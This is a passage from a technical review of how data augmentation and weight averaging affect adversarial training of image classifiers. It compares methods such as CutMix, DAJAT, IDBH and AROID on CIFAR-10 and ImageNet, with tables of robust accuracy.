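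Oh and Yun (2024), in *Provable Benefit of Cutout and CutMix for Feature Learning*, give a theoretical reason why CutMix could beat cutout. They studied two-layer networks trained on artificial data in which some useful features are rare. Cutout let the network learn features it missed without augmentation, and CutMix let it learn even rarer ones. Their proofs cover ordinary training and leave out mixup, so they don't explain why CutMix would help adversarial training more than mixup's blending does.

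### Training on simple and complex views together

Addepalli and colleagues challenged the low-level feature hypothesis with a method called Diverse Augmentation-based Joint Adversarial Training (DAJAT). They call pad and crop with flipping "simple" because it preserves low-level features, and AutoAugment "complex" because it changes them. Training on AutoAugment alone lowered the robust accuracy of a WRN-34-10 from 55.58% to 53.99%. Using AutoAugment for half of each batch gave 54.15%, so just mixing the two kinds of image didn't solve the problem.

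DAJAT keeps them partly separate. In its main version, each training step works as follows:

1. Make three views of every image, one with pad and crop and flipping, and two with AutoAugment followed by the same simple steps.
2. Attack each view separately. Each attack takes only two steps, and its limit rises gradually from near zero to 8/255 over the course of training.
3. Run all the views through the same network, but use one set of batch normalisation layers for the simple view and another for the complex views.
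4. Compute the TRADES loss on each view and add a penalty if the predictions for the three unattacked views disagree.
5. Update the weights using adversarial weight perturbation, the method of Wu and colleagues, and then update the running average.

Batch normalisation rescales a signal g inside the network:

ĝ = γ(g − μ)/σ + b

During training, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the signal in the current batch. At test time, the network uses running averages of both. Training also adjusts γ and b. DAJAT keeps two copies of all four quantities and shares all the remaining weights. The second copy increases the number of parameters by about 0.05%. Since test images are ordinary photographs, the finished network uses only the simple copy and runs as fast as before.

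The full loss is

average over views of L_TRADES + w · JS(p₀, p₁, p₂)

where p₀, p₁ and p₂ are the predictions for the three views, and w sets the weight of the penalty. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. To compute it, average the three predictions to get M, measure the KL divergence of each prediction from M, and average the results. It is zero when all three predictions agree. This penalty lets the easier view guide learning on the harder ones. It raised the clean accuracy of a ResNet-18 by 0.9 points and its robust accuracy by 0.2.

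The next table compares DAJAT with TRADES plus weight perturbation and weight averaging, each trained for 110 epochs. On the ResNet-18, the two methods took about the same time per epoch. Robust accuracy is accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Dataset and network | Clean accuracy, baseline → DAJAT | Robust accuracy, baseline → DAJAT | Robust gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 80.41% → 85.99% | 49.67% → 51.48% | 1.81 |
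| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | 85.10% → 88.90% | 55.87% → 56.96% | 1.09 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 59.88% → 66.84% | 25.52% → 27.32% | 1.80 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-34-10 | 62.73% → 68.74% | 29.59% → 31.30% | 1.71 |

The gains in clean accuracy are larger than the gains in robustness. On CIFAR-10, the baseline ResNet-18 reached 51.45% robust accuracy after 200 epochs, almost the same as DAJAT after 110. DAJAT also improved, to 52.50%, when trained for 200 epochs with more attack steps.

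Weight averaging is part of DAJAT but contributes little. It raised accuracy under GAMA, another strong attack, by 0.34 points for the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and 0.24 points for the WRN-34-10. The gain for CutMix in Rebuffi and colleagues' experiments was about five points. Weight perturbation and a gradually falling learning rate may already provide much of the same benefit.

### What DAJAT implies for the hypothesis

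DAJAT's gains come partly from training the network on three views of each picture instead of one, and not only from the complex images. Addepalli and colleagues ran a control in which the extra views were also simple, and repeated the experiment with other augmentations. They tested a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 against the GAMA attack.

| Augmentation | Robust accuracy when used alone | Clean accuracy with DAJAT | Robust accuracy with DAJAT |
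|---|---|---|---|
| Pad and crop with flipping | 50.00% | 83.62% | 51.09% |
| AutoAugment | 48.11% | 85.99% | 51.71% |
| Colour jitter | 48.82% | 84.85% | 51.62% |
| Cutout | 50.14% | 85.11% | 51.60% |
| Mixup | 45.07% | 84.24% | 50.01% |
| CutMix | 41.57% | 81.64% | 49.50% |

Extra simple views account for 1.09 of the 1.71 points that DAJAT gained with AutoAugment. The complex images seem to add about 0.6 points of robust accuracy and more than two points of clean accuracy. This split is uncertain because the paper gives two different results, 49.88% and 51.30%, for a control with one extra simple view.

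Colour jitter is the clearest counterexample to a strict version of the hypothesis. It directly changes low-level statistics and lowers robust accuracy when used alone, but within DAJAT it beat the simple views by half a point.

Other results in the paper show that low-level statistics still matter a lot. With a single set of normalisation layers, the WRN-34-10's robust accuracy fell from 57.22% to 53.86%. It fell to 44.45% when Addepalli and colleagues kept both sets but tested ordinary photographs with the set used for complex augmentations. DAJAT works by processing the altered images with separate normalisation layers, so that the ones used at test time learn from images with their low-level features intact.

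AutoAugment is also a limited test of what happens when an augmentation damages edges and texture. By Addepalli and colleagues' measurements, it changes an image's colour histogram more than twice as much as the simple augmentations do, but changes small patches only about 18% more. The results therefore show that a network can benefit from recoloured images, but not that it can benefit equally from images whose local structure is gone. Both mixup and CutMix remained worse than the simple control even within DAJAT, so this experiment can't explain the difference between them.

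### How much does the ranking depend on the set-up?

When Addepalli and colleagues used each method alone, CutMix scored 41.57% and mixup 45.07%. They traced much of CutMix's problem to the network's activation function and to the use of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Rebuffi and colleagues' networks used Swish, which is smooth, while many others use ReLU, which has a sharp corner at zero. The code that Addepalli and colleagues adopted for their follow-up tests also applied no weight decay to the batch normalisation layers.

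With both details in place, a small network trained with CutMix reached 49.18% under GAMA. Switching to ReLU reduced this to 46.60%, and restoring the weight decay reduced it to 36.36%. Either change has a larger effect than the 1.9-point gap between CutMix and mixup in the main ranking. Addepalli and colleagues didn't repeat the test with mixup, so the same details may have lowered its result too.

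The length of training matters too. At 110 epochs, a WRN-34-10 trained with CutMix scored 57.60% under 40-step PGD, only 0.68 points more than TRADES without CutMix. After 400 epochs, CutMix's lead on this architecture was almost three points under the stronger attacks, so a comparison after short training could easily miss most of the benefit.

Other groups have also found that an augmentation's value changes with the training method. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) found little benefit from CutMix when the training set included a million generated images, and suggested that the effect may depend on implementation. Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, trained WRN-34-10 networks with several losses, three times each. AutoAugment lowered AutoAttack accuracy by 0.95 points with plain adversarial training but raised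 it by 0.88 with TRADES-EMFF, a variant of TRADES. They tested neither CutMix nor mixup, so the direct evidence that CutMix is better still comes mainly from Rebuffi and colleagues' long runs with large networks.

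## Can augmentation improve robustness without weight averaging?

Yes. In 2023, two augmentation schemes designed for adversarial training beat early stopping without weight averaging, by about two and a half points on a small network and by 2.4 to 3.7 points on a larger one. In the same experiments, averaging helped CutMix no more than it helped pad and crop on the small network and only slightly more on the larger one. This calls into question the 2021 result of Rebuffi and colleagues, who found a difference of several points.

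### The dispute over AutoAugment

In *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2021), Tack, Yu and colleagues trained a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the recipe of Rice and colleagues. Their version of AutoAugment included pad and crop, flips and a 16-pixel cutout. Robust accuracy under 100-step PGD at the end of training was 44.86% with pad and crop, 49.95% with cutout added and 55.18% with AutoAugment. Augmentation alone had raised robust accuracy by ten points, which contradicted what Carmon, Gowal and their colleagues had found.

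Li and Spratling (2023), in *Data Augmentation Alone Can Improve Adversarial Training*, repeated the experiment with the same training settings but tested the networks with AutoAttack, and most of the gain disappeared.

| Comparison | Pad and crop | AutoAugment | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-step PGD, both at the end of training | 44.86% | 55.18% | 10.32 |
| AutoAttack, both at the end of training | 42.46% | 48.71% | 6.25 |
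| AutoAttack, pad and crop stopped early | 48.21% | 48.71% | 0.50 |

Li and Spratling call the robustness seen under PGD a false security. That is fair, but PGD being a weaker attack accounts for only about four of the lost points. Nearly six come from comparing AutoAugment with an early-stopped baseline instead of an overfitted one. At its own best checkpoint, AutoAugment scores 49.15%, 0.94 points ahead of pad and crop. The standard deviations over three runs were 0.38 and 0.57 points, so AutoAugment may have a small real advantage on this network.

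Tack and colleagues didn't rely on AutoAugment alone. They made two augmented copies of each image, attacked each copy separately, and added a penalty for disagreement between the two predictions:

JS( f(T₁(x) + δ₁), f(T₂(x) + δ₂) )

T₁ and T₂ are two random augmentations, δ₁ and δ₂ are the perturbations found for them, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The penalty is based on the idea that an attack reveals something about the image itself. In 77% of successful attacks, the network predicted whichever wrong class it had rated most probable before the attack. The penalty therefore trains the network to confuse both attacked copies with the same class. It raised PGD accuracy from 55.18% to 56.38%, while a penalty on the unattacked copies lowered it to 53.11%.

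With this penalty, the gain held under AutoAttack and early stopping. The best checkpoint's robust accuracy rose from 47.63% to 49.05% on the ResNet and from 51.24% to 54.08% on a WRN-34-10.

Tack and colleagues attribute earlier groups' failure to benefit from AutoAugment to the TRADES loss, which made their own networks much less confident when they combined it with strong augmentation. At the end of training, TRADES reached 46.32% accuracy under AutoAttack with pad and crop and 46.03% with AutoAugment. Using pad and crop for the first 100 epochs and AutoAugment afterwards gave 48.50%, below the 49.32% of early-stopped TRADES with pad and crop. But Gowal and colleagues had tested AutoAugment with plain adversarial training, so TRADES can't explain their result. Li and Spratling suggest that some groups used only AutoAugment's colour and shape operations, without cutout, and that network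 size also mattered.

### How hard should an augmentation be?

Li and Spratling then tried to find out what makes an augmentation useful in adversarial training. They first measured its hardness:

hardness = robust accuracy on normal test images / robust accuracy on augmented test images

Both accuracies come from one network adversarially trained without augmentation. It classified 46.93% of normal test images correctly under 50-step PGD. If rotating the images lowers this to 30%, the rotation has a hardness of 46.93/30, or 1.56. They set the strength of each operation to match seven levels of hardness, from 1.04 to 3.12. Rotation angles ranged from 3 to 31 degrees, and cutout squares from 3 to 18 pixels wide.

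They trained a WRN-34-1, a very narrow network, with one operation at a time and repeated each run five times. To keep variety constant, they fixed anything random about the operation. Cutout, for example, blanked out the same square throughout training.

The late decline in robust accuracy generally shrank as hardness rose. Clean and robust accuracy roughly went through three phases:

1. Both rise. This happened only with a few operations at low hardness.
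2. Clean accuracy falls while robust accuracy keeps rising.
3. Both fall, even though there is less and less overfitting.

Li and Spratling explain the phases by the network's capacity. At first the network can fit the harder images and benefits from them. Later it can't fit them all, but its robustness generalises better to new images. Eventually it fits so poorly that better generalisation no longer makes up for it. Rice and colleagues had suspected something similar about strong cutout and mixup.

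The evidence for the third phase comes from combinations of operations, with robustness measured by AutoAttack. On the same small network, final robust accuracy was 43.84% with pad and crop, 44.43% with cutout added, 43.28% with AutoAugment and 41.92% with TrivialAugment, which applies a random operation at a random strength. Clean accuracy fell from 78.96% to 73.37% over the same sequence. These augmentations differ in more than hardness, so comparing them gives weaker evidence than testing a single operation at increasing strengths would.

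The hardness ratio also has a flaw. Results for sliding the image sideways or up and down showed no clear trend as hardness rose, and the third level did no better than training without augmentation. The ratio measures how much an augmentation hurts a network that has never seen it, which isn't the same as how difficult it is to learn. A network may easily learn to ignore a black strip at the edge of an image, however wide the strip is. Li and Spratling acknowledge the problem and leave a better measure to future work.

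### Three ways to add variety

Next they held average hardness roughly constant and varied diversity in three ways.

| Source of variety | What they changed | Effect on the final network |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Chose each image's operation from a pool of up to ten | Higher clean and robust accuracy, especially at greater hardness |
| Position | Let cutout and cropping vary their location instead of fixing it | Large gains in both at almost every hardness |
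| Strength | Drew the strength from a wider range with the same average | Higher clean accuracy for most operations, but higher robust accuracy only for cutout, cropping and rotation |

The results for type and position are consistent and help explain why cutout is more useful than its simplicity suggests. Cutout can place a small square in hundreds of positions, while a rotation by a given angle has only two versions, clockwise and anticlockwise.

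But these experiments measured robust accuracy at the end of training, so they don't show that variety raises the best checkpoint's robust accuracy. The evidence for that is the performance of the scheme that Li and Spratling built on these findings.

### Cropshift and IDBH

The first part of the scheme is Cropshift, a replacement for pad and crop. It has a strength N, the total number of rows and columns to remove, and works as follows:

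1. Split N at random between rows and columns.
2. Remove them from the edges of the image, dividing them at random between opposite sides.
3. Paste the remaining rectangle at a random position on a black canvas of the original size.

With N = 8, Cropshift might remove three columns and five rows from a 32 by 32 image, leaving a piece 29 pixels wide and 27 high, which can go anywhere it fits. Pad and crop is more restricted, because it can never trim both sides at once, and if it removes three columns from the left, the black strip always appears on the right. It also removes anywhere from nothing to four rows and four columns, so its hardness is difficult to control.

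Cropshift is the second of four layers in the full scheme, Improved Diversity and Balanced Hardness (IDBH):

1. Flip half the images left to right.
2. Apply Cropshift to most images, with N drawn from a range.
3. Apply one of nine colour and shape operations, such as changing the contrast, rotating or shearing.
4. Apply random erasing, a form of cutout that blanks out a rectangle of varying size and proportions.

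Li and Spratling searched over eight settings for Cropshift, two for the colour and shape layer, and five for erasing. Each of the 80 combinations needed a complete adversarial training run. They tuned the layers together because equally hard augmentations can differ in variety. Strengthening Cropshift adds variety, but strengthening a colour change adds hardly any.

The search produced very different settings for different networks. For the tiny WRN-34-1, N was at most 5 and there was no erasing. For the PreAct ResNet-18, N went up to 10, and erasing removed 2% to 33% of the image. A "weak" version erased part of half the images, and a "strong" version erased part of every image.

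The IDBH experiments used the test images to choose each run's best checkpoint, and the paper mentions no separate images for the search over 80 settings. IDBH's results are therefore probably a little too high, but its lead is too large to come mostly from this.

### Results on the small network

The next table gives AutoAttack accuracy for the PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs.

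| Augmentation | Best, no averaging | Final, no averaging | Best, with averaging | Final, with averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pad and crop | 48.21% | 42.46% | 49.18% | 42.93% |
| Cutout | 49.18% | 47.75% | 50.18% | 48.76% |
| CutMix | 49.73% | 48.09% | 50.57% | 47.50% |
| AutoAugment | 49.15% | 48.71% | 49.53% | 49.59% |
| TrivialAugment | 48.83% | 48.62% | 49.25% | 49.42% |
| IDBH, weak | 50.34% | 48.94% | 51.73% | 49.88% |
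| IDBH, strong | 50.74% | 49.99% | 51.49% | 50.77% |

Without weight averaging, strong IDBH raised robust accuracy at the best checkpoint by 2.53 points. Even its final network was 1.78 points more robust than pad and crop with early stopping. Clean accuracy at the best checkpoint also rose, from 82.50% to 83.96%. The gain in robustness is several times its standard error, and the 2020 experiments had failed to produce such a gain.

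Cropshift accounts for only about 0.6 points of the 2.5-point gain. When Li and Spratling replaced it in IDBH with a tuned version of pad and crop, the best checkpoint's robust accuracy fell from 50.74% to 50.15%. The rest of the gain came from combining and tuning existing operations.

Cutout and CutMix also beat the baseline here, by 0.97 and 1.52 points. Rice and colleagues had found no such gain from cutout under PGD. Li and Spratling tuned the size of the cutout square for each network, and the best size was 20 pixels for this network and 8 for the WRN-34-1. CutMix also had the advantage of a longer training run.

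Augmentation settings that suit one network can harm another. AutoAugment raised the ResNet's robustness by 0.94 points but lowered the WRN-34-1's by 2.49. IDBH, which used separate settings for each network, raised the WRN-34-1's robustness from 45.11% to 46.15%.

On SVHN, IDBH raised the best checkpoint from 47.48% to 54.56%. The baseline used no augmentation, so this seven-point gain isn't comparable with the others. It still suggests that augmentation can work well on SVHN, where Rebuffi and colleagues had gained only half a point from CutMix. Unlike CutMix, IDBH never adds digits from another picture.

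### A larger network, and combinations with other methods

The WRN-34-10 results are a better test of whether the scheme generalises, because Li and Spratling lacked the resources for a new search and reused the ResNet's settings.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pad and crop | 85.90% | 53.42% | 48.22% |
| IDBH, strong | 88.61% | 55.83% | 54.01% |
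| IDBH, weak, with weight averaging | 89.04% | 57.70% | 54.10% |
| IDBH, weak, with weight perturbation | 88.47% | 57.88% | 57.68% |
| IDBH, weak, with both | 89.00% | 58.16% | 58.13% |

IDBH alone gained 2.41 points, almost as much as on the ResNet. Averaging or adversarial weight perturbation seems to add about two more, though the strength of IDBH also differs in that comparison. Perturbation almost eliminated the late decline, while the averaged network still lost 3.6 points by the end. Adding averaging to perturbation improved the best checkpoint by only 0.28 points.

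Augmentation can therefore improve robustness without averaging, but it doesn't make averaging redundant. Rebuffi and colleagues reached 58.09% on this architecture with CutMix and averaging, and IDBH matched that only with both extra methods.

Later gains have been smaller. When combined with weight averaging and perturbation, *DAT* (2024), which mixes the amplitudes of an image's frequencies, beat IDBH on the WRN-34-10 by about 0.48 points under AutoAttack and by 1.18 points under 20-step PGD.

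### Learning the augmentation during training

IDBH applies the same settings to every image from the first epoch to the last. Li, Qiu and Spratling (2023), in *AROID*, instead trained a second network to choose augmentations for each image while the classifier was still learning. This policy network outputs probabilities for different flips, crops, colour and shape operations, and erasures. It learns to favour augmentations with a high score:

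score = V − λA

V is how much an attack raises the classifier's loss on the augmented image. A is how much the augmentation alone raises the loss of a reference network that was trained in the ordinary way, without augmentation. A high V means the classifier is still vulnerable on images of this kind. A high A suggests the augmentation has changed the image too much, and λ sets the weight given to A. A further term keeps any one choice from becoming too likely or too unlikely.

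The image operations don't provide usable gradients, so the policy network learns by trial and error. It samples eight augmentations for an image and raises the probability of those that score above average. It does this once every five training steps, which adds at most 44% to the compute used for training.

On the PreAct ResNet-18, AROID's robust accuracy was barely higher than IDBH's (50.57% against 50.47%), but its search took 9.5 hours on an A100 GPU, compared with 413 for IDBH. Choosing at random from AROID's operations gave 49.18%, so learning the policy added about 1.4 points. Without the term that maintains variety, the policy converged to a few augmentations and robust accuracy fell to 22.47%.

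The advantage was clearer on the WRN-34-10. None of these networks used weight averaging.

| Augmentation | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 best robust | CIFAR-10 final robust | CIFAR-100 best robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pad and crop | 85.83% | 52.26% | 46.6% | 27.98% |
| Cutout | 86.95% | 52.89% | 51.0% | 27.51% |
| CutMix | 86.88% | 53.38% | 49.8% | 27.49% |
| AutoAugment | 87.71% | 54.60% | 54.0% | 29.08% |
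| TrivialAugment | 87.35% | 53.86% | 53.1% | 28.97% |
| IDBH | 88.61% | 55.29% | 53.4% | 29.03% |
| AROID | 88.99% | 55.91% | 55.0% | 29.75% |

AROID gained 3.65 points on CIFAR-10. Using a larger network with pad and crop did not match this gain, reaching at most 52.98% with over 40% more weights. The baseline may be slightly low by chance, since Li and Spratling had measured 53.42% with nominally the same architecture and recipe. Their figure would reduce AROID's gain to about 2.5 points.

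AutoAugment alone raised robust accuracy by 2.34 points here, but Sournac and colleagues saw it lower robust accuracy on the same architecture, also with plain adversarial training. Its effect is still unsettled and probably depends on set-up details that papers don't always report.

AROID's choices over time fit what other groups have found about overfitting. For an image Li and colleagues tracked through training, the policy rarely erased large areas before the learning rate first dropped at epoch 100. Tack and colleagues had switched to AutoAugment at the same point in their TRADES run. The policy also learned to avoid Solarize and Posterize, two of the operations Rebuffi and colleagues had found harmful.

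### Do these results fit the 2021 account?

The hypothesis of Rebuffi and colleagues, that averaging helps most when robust accuracy stays steady, fits the later experiments less well than their own.

| Network | Gain from averaging, pad and crop (points) | Gain from averaging, CutMix (points) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreAct ResNet-18 | 0.97 | 0.84 | −0.13 |
| WRN-34-10 | 2.03 | 2.65 | 0.62 |

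The right-hand column shows the interaction between CutMix and averaging. The 2021 estimates ranged from about 2.4 to 4.2 points. On the ResNet, the effects of the two changes were additive, so testing them separately would have led to the right conclusion.

The small gain for CutMix doesn't by itself refute the hypothesis, because CutMix didn't keep robust accuracy steady in these runs. On the ResNet, robust accuracy fell by 1.65 points without averaging and by 3.07 points, to 47.50%, with it. The results for AutoAugment and TrivialAugment are harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. Their robust accuracy fell by less than half a point, so they should have benefited most from averaging, but their best checkpoints gained only about 0.4 points. Pad and crop, which overfitted badly, gained more than twice as much.

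The results at the end of training fit the hypothesis better. Averaging added 0.88 points with AutoAugment and 0.80 with TrivialAugment, compared with 0.47 with pad and crop, but it lowered CutMix's result by 0.59. The best-checkpoint figures for AutoAugment may also be too low, because Li and Spratling chose the checkpoints with ten-step PGD, which can be unreliable for models trained with AutoAugment. On the WRN-34-1, the AutoAugment checkpoint selected as best did worse under AutoAttack than the final one.

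A 400-epoch experiment on the WRN-34-10 is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. Li and colleagues added CutMix to AROID's list of operations, which reduced the late decline from 2.23 points to 0.62. Under the hypothesis, averaging should then have helped more, but its gain at the best checkpoint fell from 1.75 points to 0.88. With averaging, the two versions peaked at 57.31% and 57.32%.

### Why might the interaction have shrunk?

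Capacity may explain the difference, since the PreAct ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights and the main network of 2021 had 36 million. With averaging, the results for small networks agree fairly well. CutMix beat pad and crop by 1.76 points on the ResNet-18 of Rebuffi and colleagues and by 1.39 points on that of Li and Spratling. Rebuffi and colleagues gave no ResNet-18 results without averaging, so the interaction may always have been small on such networks. But capacity can't fully explain the difference, because the WRN-34-10 has 46 million weights and still showed an interaction of only 0.62 points.

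The loss probably matters too. Rebuffi and colleagues used TRADES, while the later experiments used plain adversarial training. When Li and colleagues trained the PreAct ResNet-18 with TRADES, cutout scored 48.98% and AutoAugment 48.64%, slightly below pad and crop at 49.10%. With plain adversarial training, both had beaten pad and crop by almost a point. TRADES could have made CutMix look worse without averaging in 2021, which would enlarge the interaction between CutMix and weight averaging. But Li and colleagues didn't test CutMix with TRADES, and Sournac and colleagues found that a variant of TRADES made AutoAugment more useful.

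Whether an augmentation helps can also depend on the loss. Liu (2023), in *Revisiting and Advancing Adversarial Training Through A Simple Baseline*, trained a ResNet-18 with and without random erasing. With the usual cross-entropy loss, erasing lowered the best AutoAttack result from 47.88% to 47.55%. With a squared-error loss, it raised the best result from 48.43% to 49.75%. Erasing improved the final network with both losses, by 4.45 points with cross-entropy and 2.66 points with squared error.

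Averaging seems to help more when training is longer. With AROID's original operations, it added 0.76 points after 200 epochs and 1.75 after 400. Rebuffi and colleagues trained for 400 epochs, while the WRN-34-10 comparison of CutMix with pad and crop apparently used 200. Training length is a less convincing explanation for the ResNet result, because Li and Spratling had already extended CutMix's training to follow the 2021 recipe.

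Two differences in the averaging remain untested. The later experiments used 128 images per step instead of 512, so at the same decay rate of 0.999, the average reached back only about 2.6 epochs instead of ten. CutMix had benefited from a long average in 2021. The later runs also lowered the learning rate twice, which may have left less noise for averaging to remove.

The strength of CutMix also differed. Rebuffi and colleagues made all patch sizes equally likely. Li and Spratling chose α = 0.25 for the PreAct ResNet-18, and Li and colleagues reused it on the WRN-34-10 without tuning. At that value, about 60% of the mixed images take at least 90% of their area from one picture, compared with about 20% when all sizes are equally likely. The larger network might have benefited from much stronger mixing. Future work could repeat the 2021 comparison on a WRN-28-10 and change the loss, batch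 size, learning-rate schedule and patch sizes one at a time, which would show which of them produced the large interaction.

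## Do the gains carry over to ImageNet and to transformers?

The gains carry over for some networks. On ImageNet, strong augmentation raised the robust accuracy of a convolutional network by about five points when training started from ordinary pretrained weights. But for a transformer trained from random weights, removing strong augmentation raised robust accuracy by more than nine points. Weight averaging made little difference in the one ImageNet recipe for which its effect was reported. Rebuffi and colleagues found a large interaction between CutMix and weight averaging in 2021, but it remains untested on ImageNet.

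The standard version of ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, and most networks take them as input at 224 by 224 pixels. Researchers usually set the ℓ∞ limit at 4/255, half the CIFAR-10 limit, so robust accuracies on the two datasets aren't comparable. A vision transformer, or ViT, cuts the image into patches and combines information from all of them using an operation called attention. Convolutional networks are built to favor local patterns, while transformers have to learn to do so. Ordinary training recipes for transformers therefore rely on heavy augmentation.

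Two groups disagreed on whether adversarial training should use heavy augmentation. Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022), in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, recommended dropping all of it, while Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, recommended keeping it.

| | Light recipe (2022) | Heavy recipe (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Main networks | XCiT, a transformer variant | ViT and ConvNeXt, a modernised convolutional network |
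| Starting weights | Random | From ordinary training on ImageNet |
| Augmentation | Random crops, flips, colour jitter | RandAugment, mixup, CutMix, random erasing |
| Weight averaging | None mentioned | Yes |
| Attack limit | ℓ∞, 4/255 | ℓ∞, 4/255 |
| Attack steps in training | Mostly one | Mostly two |
| Epochs | 110 | 50 to 300 |
| Main test of augmentation | All 16 combinations of four heavy augmentations | Crops only against the full heavy set, on six networks |

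### Transformers trained from scratch

Debenedetti and colleagues tested augmentations on 100 ImageNet classes with XCiT-N12, a network of 3 million weights. Every run used crops, flips and colour jitter, and the runs differed in which of mixup, CutMix, RandAugment and random erasing they added. Robust accuracy against the first attack in AutoAttack was 39.22% with none of these four and 35.38% with all of them.

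They trained all 16 combinations, so each augmentation's effect can also be averaged over the eight pairs of runs that differ only in that augmentation.

| Augmentation | Robust accuracy when added alone | Change when added alone (points) | Average change over eight pairs (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random erasing | 39.22% | 0.00 | −0.51 |
| Mixup | 38.56% | −0.66 | +0.63 |
| RandAugment | 37.64% | −1.58 | −2.28 |
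| CutMix | 36.30% | −2.92 | −2.35 |

CutMix, the best single augmentation in the 2021 experiments on CIFAR-10, did the most harm here. Mixup's average effect was positive only because it raised robust accuracy by 2.4 points in runs that also used CutMix. In runs without CutMix, it lowered robust accuracy by 1.1 points. When both are on, training software often applies only one of them to each batch, so mixup may have helped simply by reducing the number of CutMix images.

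A network this small may have too little capacity for heavily augmented images. With all four augmentations, its clean accuracy fell by more than ten points. But Debenedetti and colleagues then trained XCiT-S12, which has 26 million weights, on all of ImageNet, and the harm was larger. They started from the ordinary transformer recipe and changed one thing at a time:

| Change | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
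|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recipe with heavy augmentation | 71.68% | 28.70% |
| + raise the attack limit gradually over ten epochs | 71.98% | 29.36% |
| + light augmentation only | 71.70% | 38.78% |
| + ten times the weight decay | 72.34% | 41.78% |

Switching to light augmentation raised robust accuracy by 9.42 points and left clean accuracy almost unchanged. The network trained on heavily augmented images could evidently classify ordinary photographs well, so a general failure to fit the data doesn't explain its poor robustness.

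The attack used in training may explain more. Debenedetti and colleagues compared the loss that a short attack reached with the loss after 200 steps of PGD. Short attacks fell much further below the 200-step loss on the network with heavy augmentation, so that network had been trained against weak attacks. The comparison doesn't prove that augmentation was responsible, because the two networks also differed in weight decay.

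A ViT-S from the toolkit later described in *EasyRobust* (2025) fits this explanation. It was trained with the heavy recipe and a three-step attack, and it scored 39.24%. The same architecture had scored 32.70% with heavy augmentation and a one-step attack, and 37.90% with the light recipe. The stronger attack could account for the difference, but so could training length. Debenedetti and colleagues say the toolkit's models were trained for 300 epochs, while Singh and colleagues list 90 for this model.

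### Starting from a pretrained network

Singh and colleagues started adversarial training from networks that were already accurate after ordinary training. They tested three architectures of similar size: ConvNeXt, ViT, and an "isotropic" ConvNeXt, which uses convolutions but, like a ViT, keeps the same resolution throughout. They also tested each with a convolutional stem, which replaces the initial step of cutting the image into patches with a few convolutional layers. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack. The first three columns of results are for 50 epochs of training.

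| Network | Random start, crops only | Pretrained, crops only | Pretrained, heavy augmentation | The same, 300 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 37.1% | 41.6% | 46.5% | 48.6% |
| ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem | 37.6% | 42.2% | 47.5% | 49.5% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | 31.7% | 38.9% | 38.5% | 44.2% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S, convolutional stem | 33.5% | 41.8% | 42.1% | 45.9% |
| ViT-S | 31.8% | 39.1% | 39.2% | 44.0% |
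| ViT-S, convolutional stem | 34.4% | 44.3% | 44.0% | 48.1% |

Pretraining improved every network by 4.5 to 9.9 points. Heavy augmentation then added about five points to the two ConvNeXts and changed the other four networks by less than half a point.

The five-point gain is relative to a weak baseline that used only random crops, which is less augmentation than even the light recipe. When Singh and colleagues trained the ConvNeXt with a convolutional stem using the light recipe's augmentations, it reached 45.3%. Flips and colour jitter therefore account for 3.1 of the 5.3 points, and the heavy augmentations for the other 2.2. The matching ViT scored 44.3% with crops only, 43.6% with light augmentation and 44.0% with heavy. These differences could easily be chance, since the test used 5,000 images.

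### Can both recipes be right?

Starting weights probably explain much of the disagreement. Both groups found that a ConvNeXt could not learn with heavy augmentation from a random start. In Debenedetti and colleagues' run, it ended with 0.08% accuracy even on clean images. Singh and colleagues could use heavy augmentation from the first epoch when they started from pretrained weights. Nearly all of those weights came from ordinary training with heavy augmentation, so the networks could already classify such images and only had to become robust on them.

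Pretraining on a much larger version of ImageNet brought no further benefit. After 50 epochs, it raised robust accuracy by 0.2 points for ConvNeXt-T and lowered it by 0.4 points for ViT-B. A good starting point seems to matter more here than additional ordinary images. Transformers depend on pretraining even more on small datasets. On CIFAR-10, XCiT-S12 reached 39.49% robust accuracy when trained from random initialization and 56.14% after adversarial pretraining on ImageNet, both at the 8/255 perturbation limit.

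The best weight decay also differed between the recipes. A value of 0.5 worked best with light augmentation and a random start. With heavy augmentation and a pretrained start, the same value cut the ConvNeXt's robust accuracy from 47.5% to 27.5% and the ViT's from 44.0% to 37.2%. Weight decay and augmentation both restrict how closely a network can fit its training images, so using a lot of both may restrict it too much. Strong weight decay could also have erased useful pretrained weights.

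Model size is a weaker explanation. Another group trained a ViT-B, which is about four times the size of a ViT-S, with heavy augmentation for 300 epochs and reached 53.5%. Singh and colleagues credit the model's size and the long schedule for making training work at all. That fits the CIFAR-10 results, where larger networks handled augmentation better. But neither study compares light and heavy augmentation on a ViT-B, and size can't explain why heavy augmentation helped ConvNeXt-T but not ViT-S, since they are nearly the same size.

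Training length could explain that difference. Going from 50 to 300 epochs added about two points to the ConvNeXts and 3.8 to 5.7 points to the other networks. Singh and colleagues conclude that ViTs and isotropic ConvNeXts need longer training to benefit from heavy augmentation. This is plausible, but they didn't train any network for 300 epochs with crops only, so the extra epochs might have helped just as much without heavy augmentation.

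### Weight averaging at ImageNet scale

Singh and colleagues included weight averaging to match the standard ConvNeXt recipe and observed "little to no effect" on robustness, but they give no figures. Their main text gives a decay rate of 0.9999 and their appendix 0.999. For their small networks, one epoch is about 920 training steps, so the average covered about eleven epochs at the first rate or just over one at the second. Only the longer average would be comparable with the one that worked well with CutMix in 2021.

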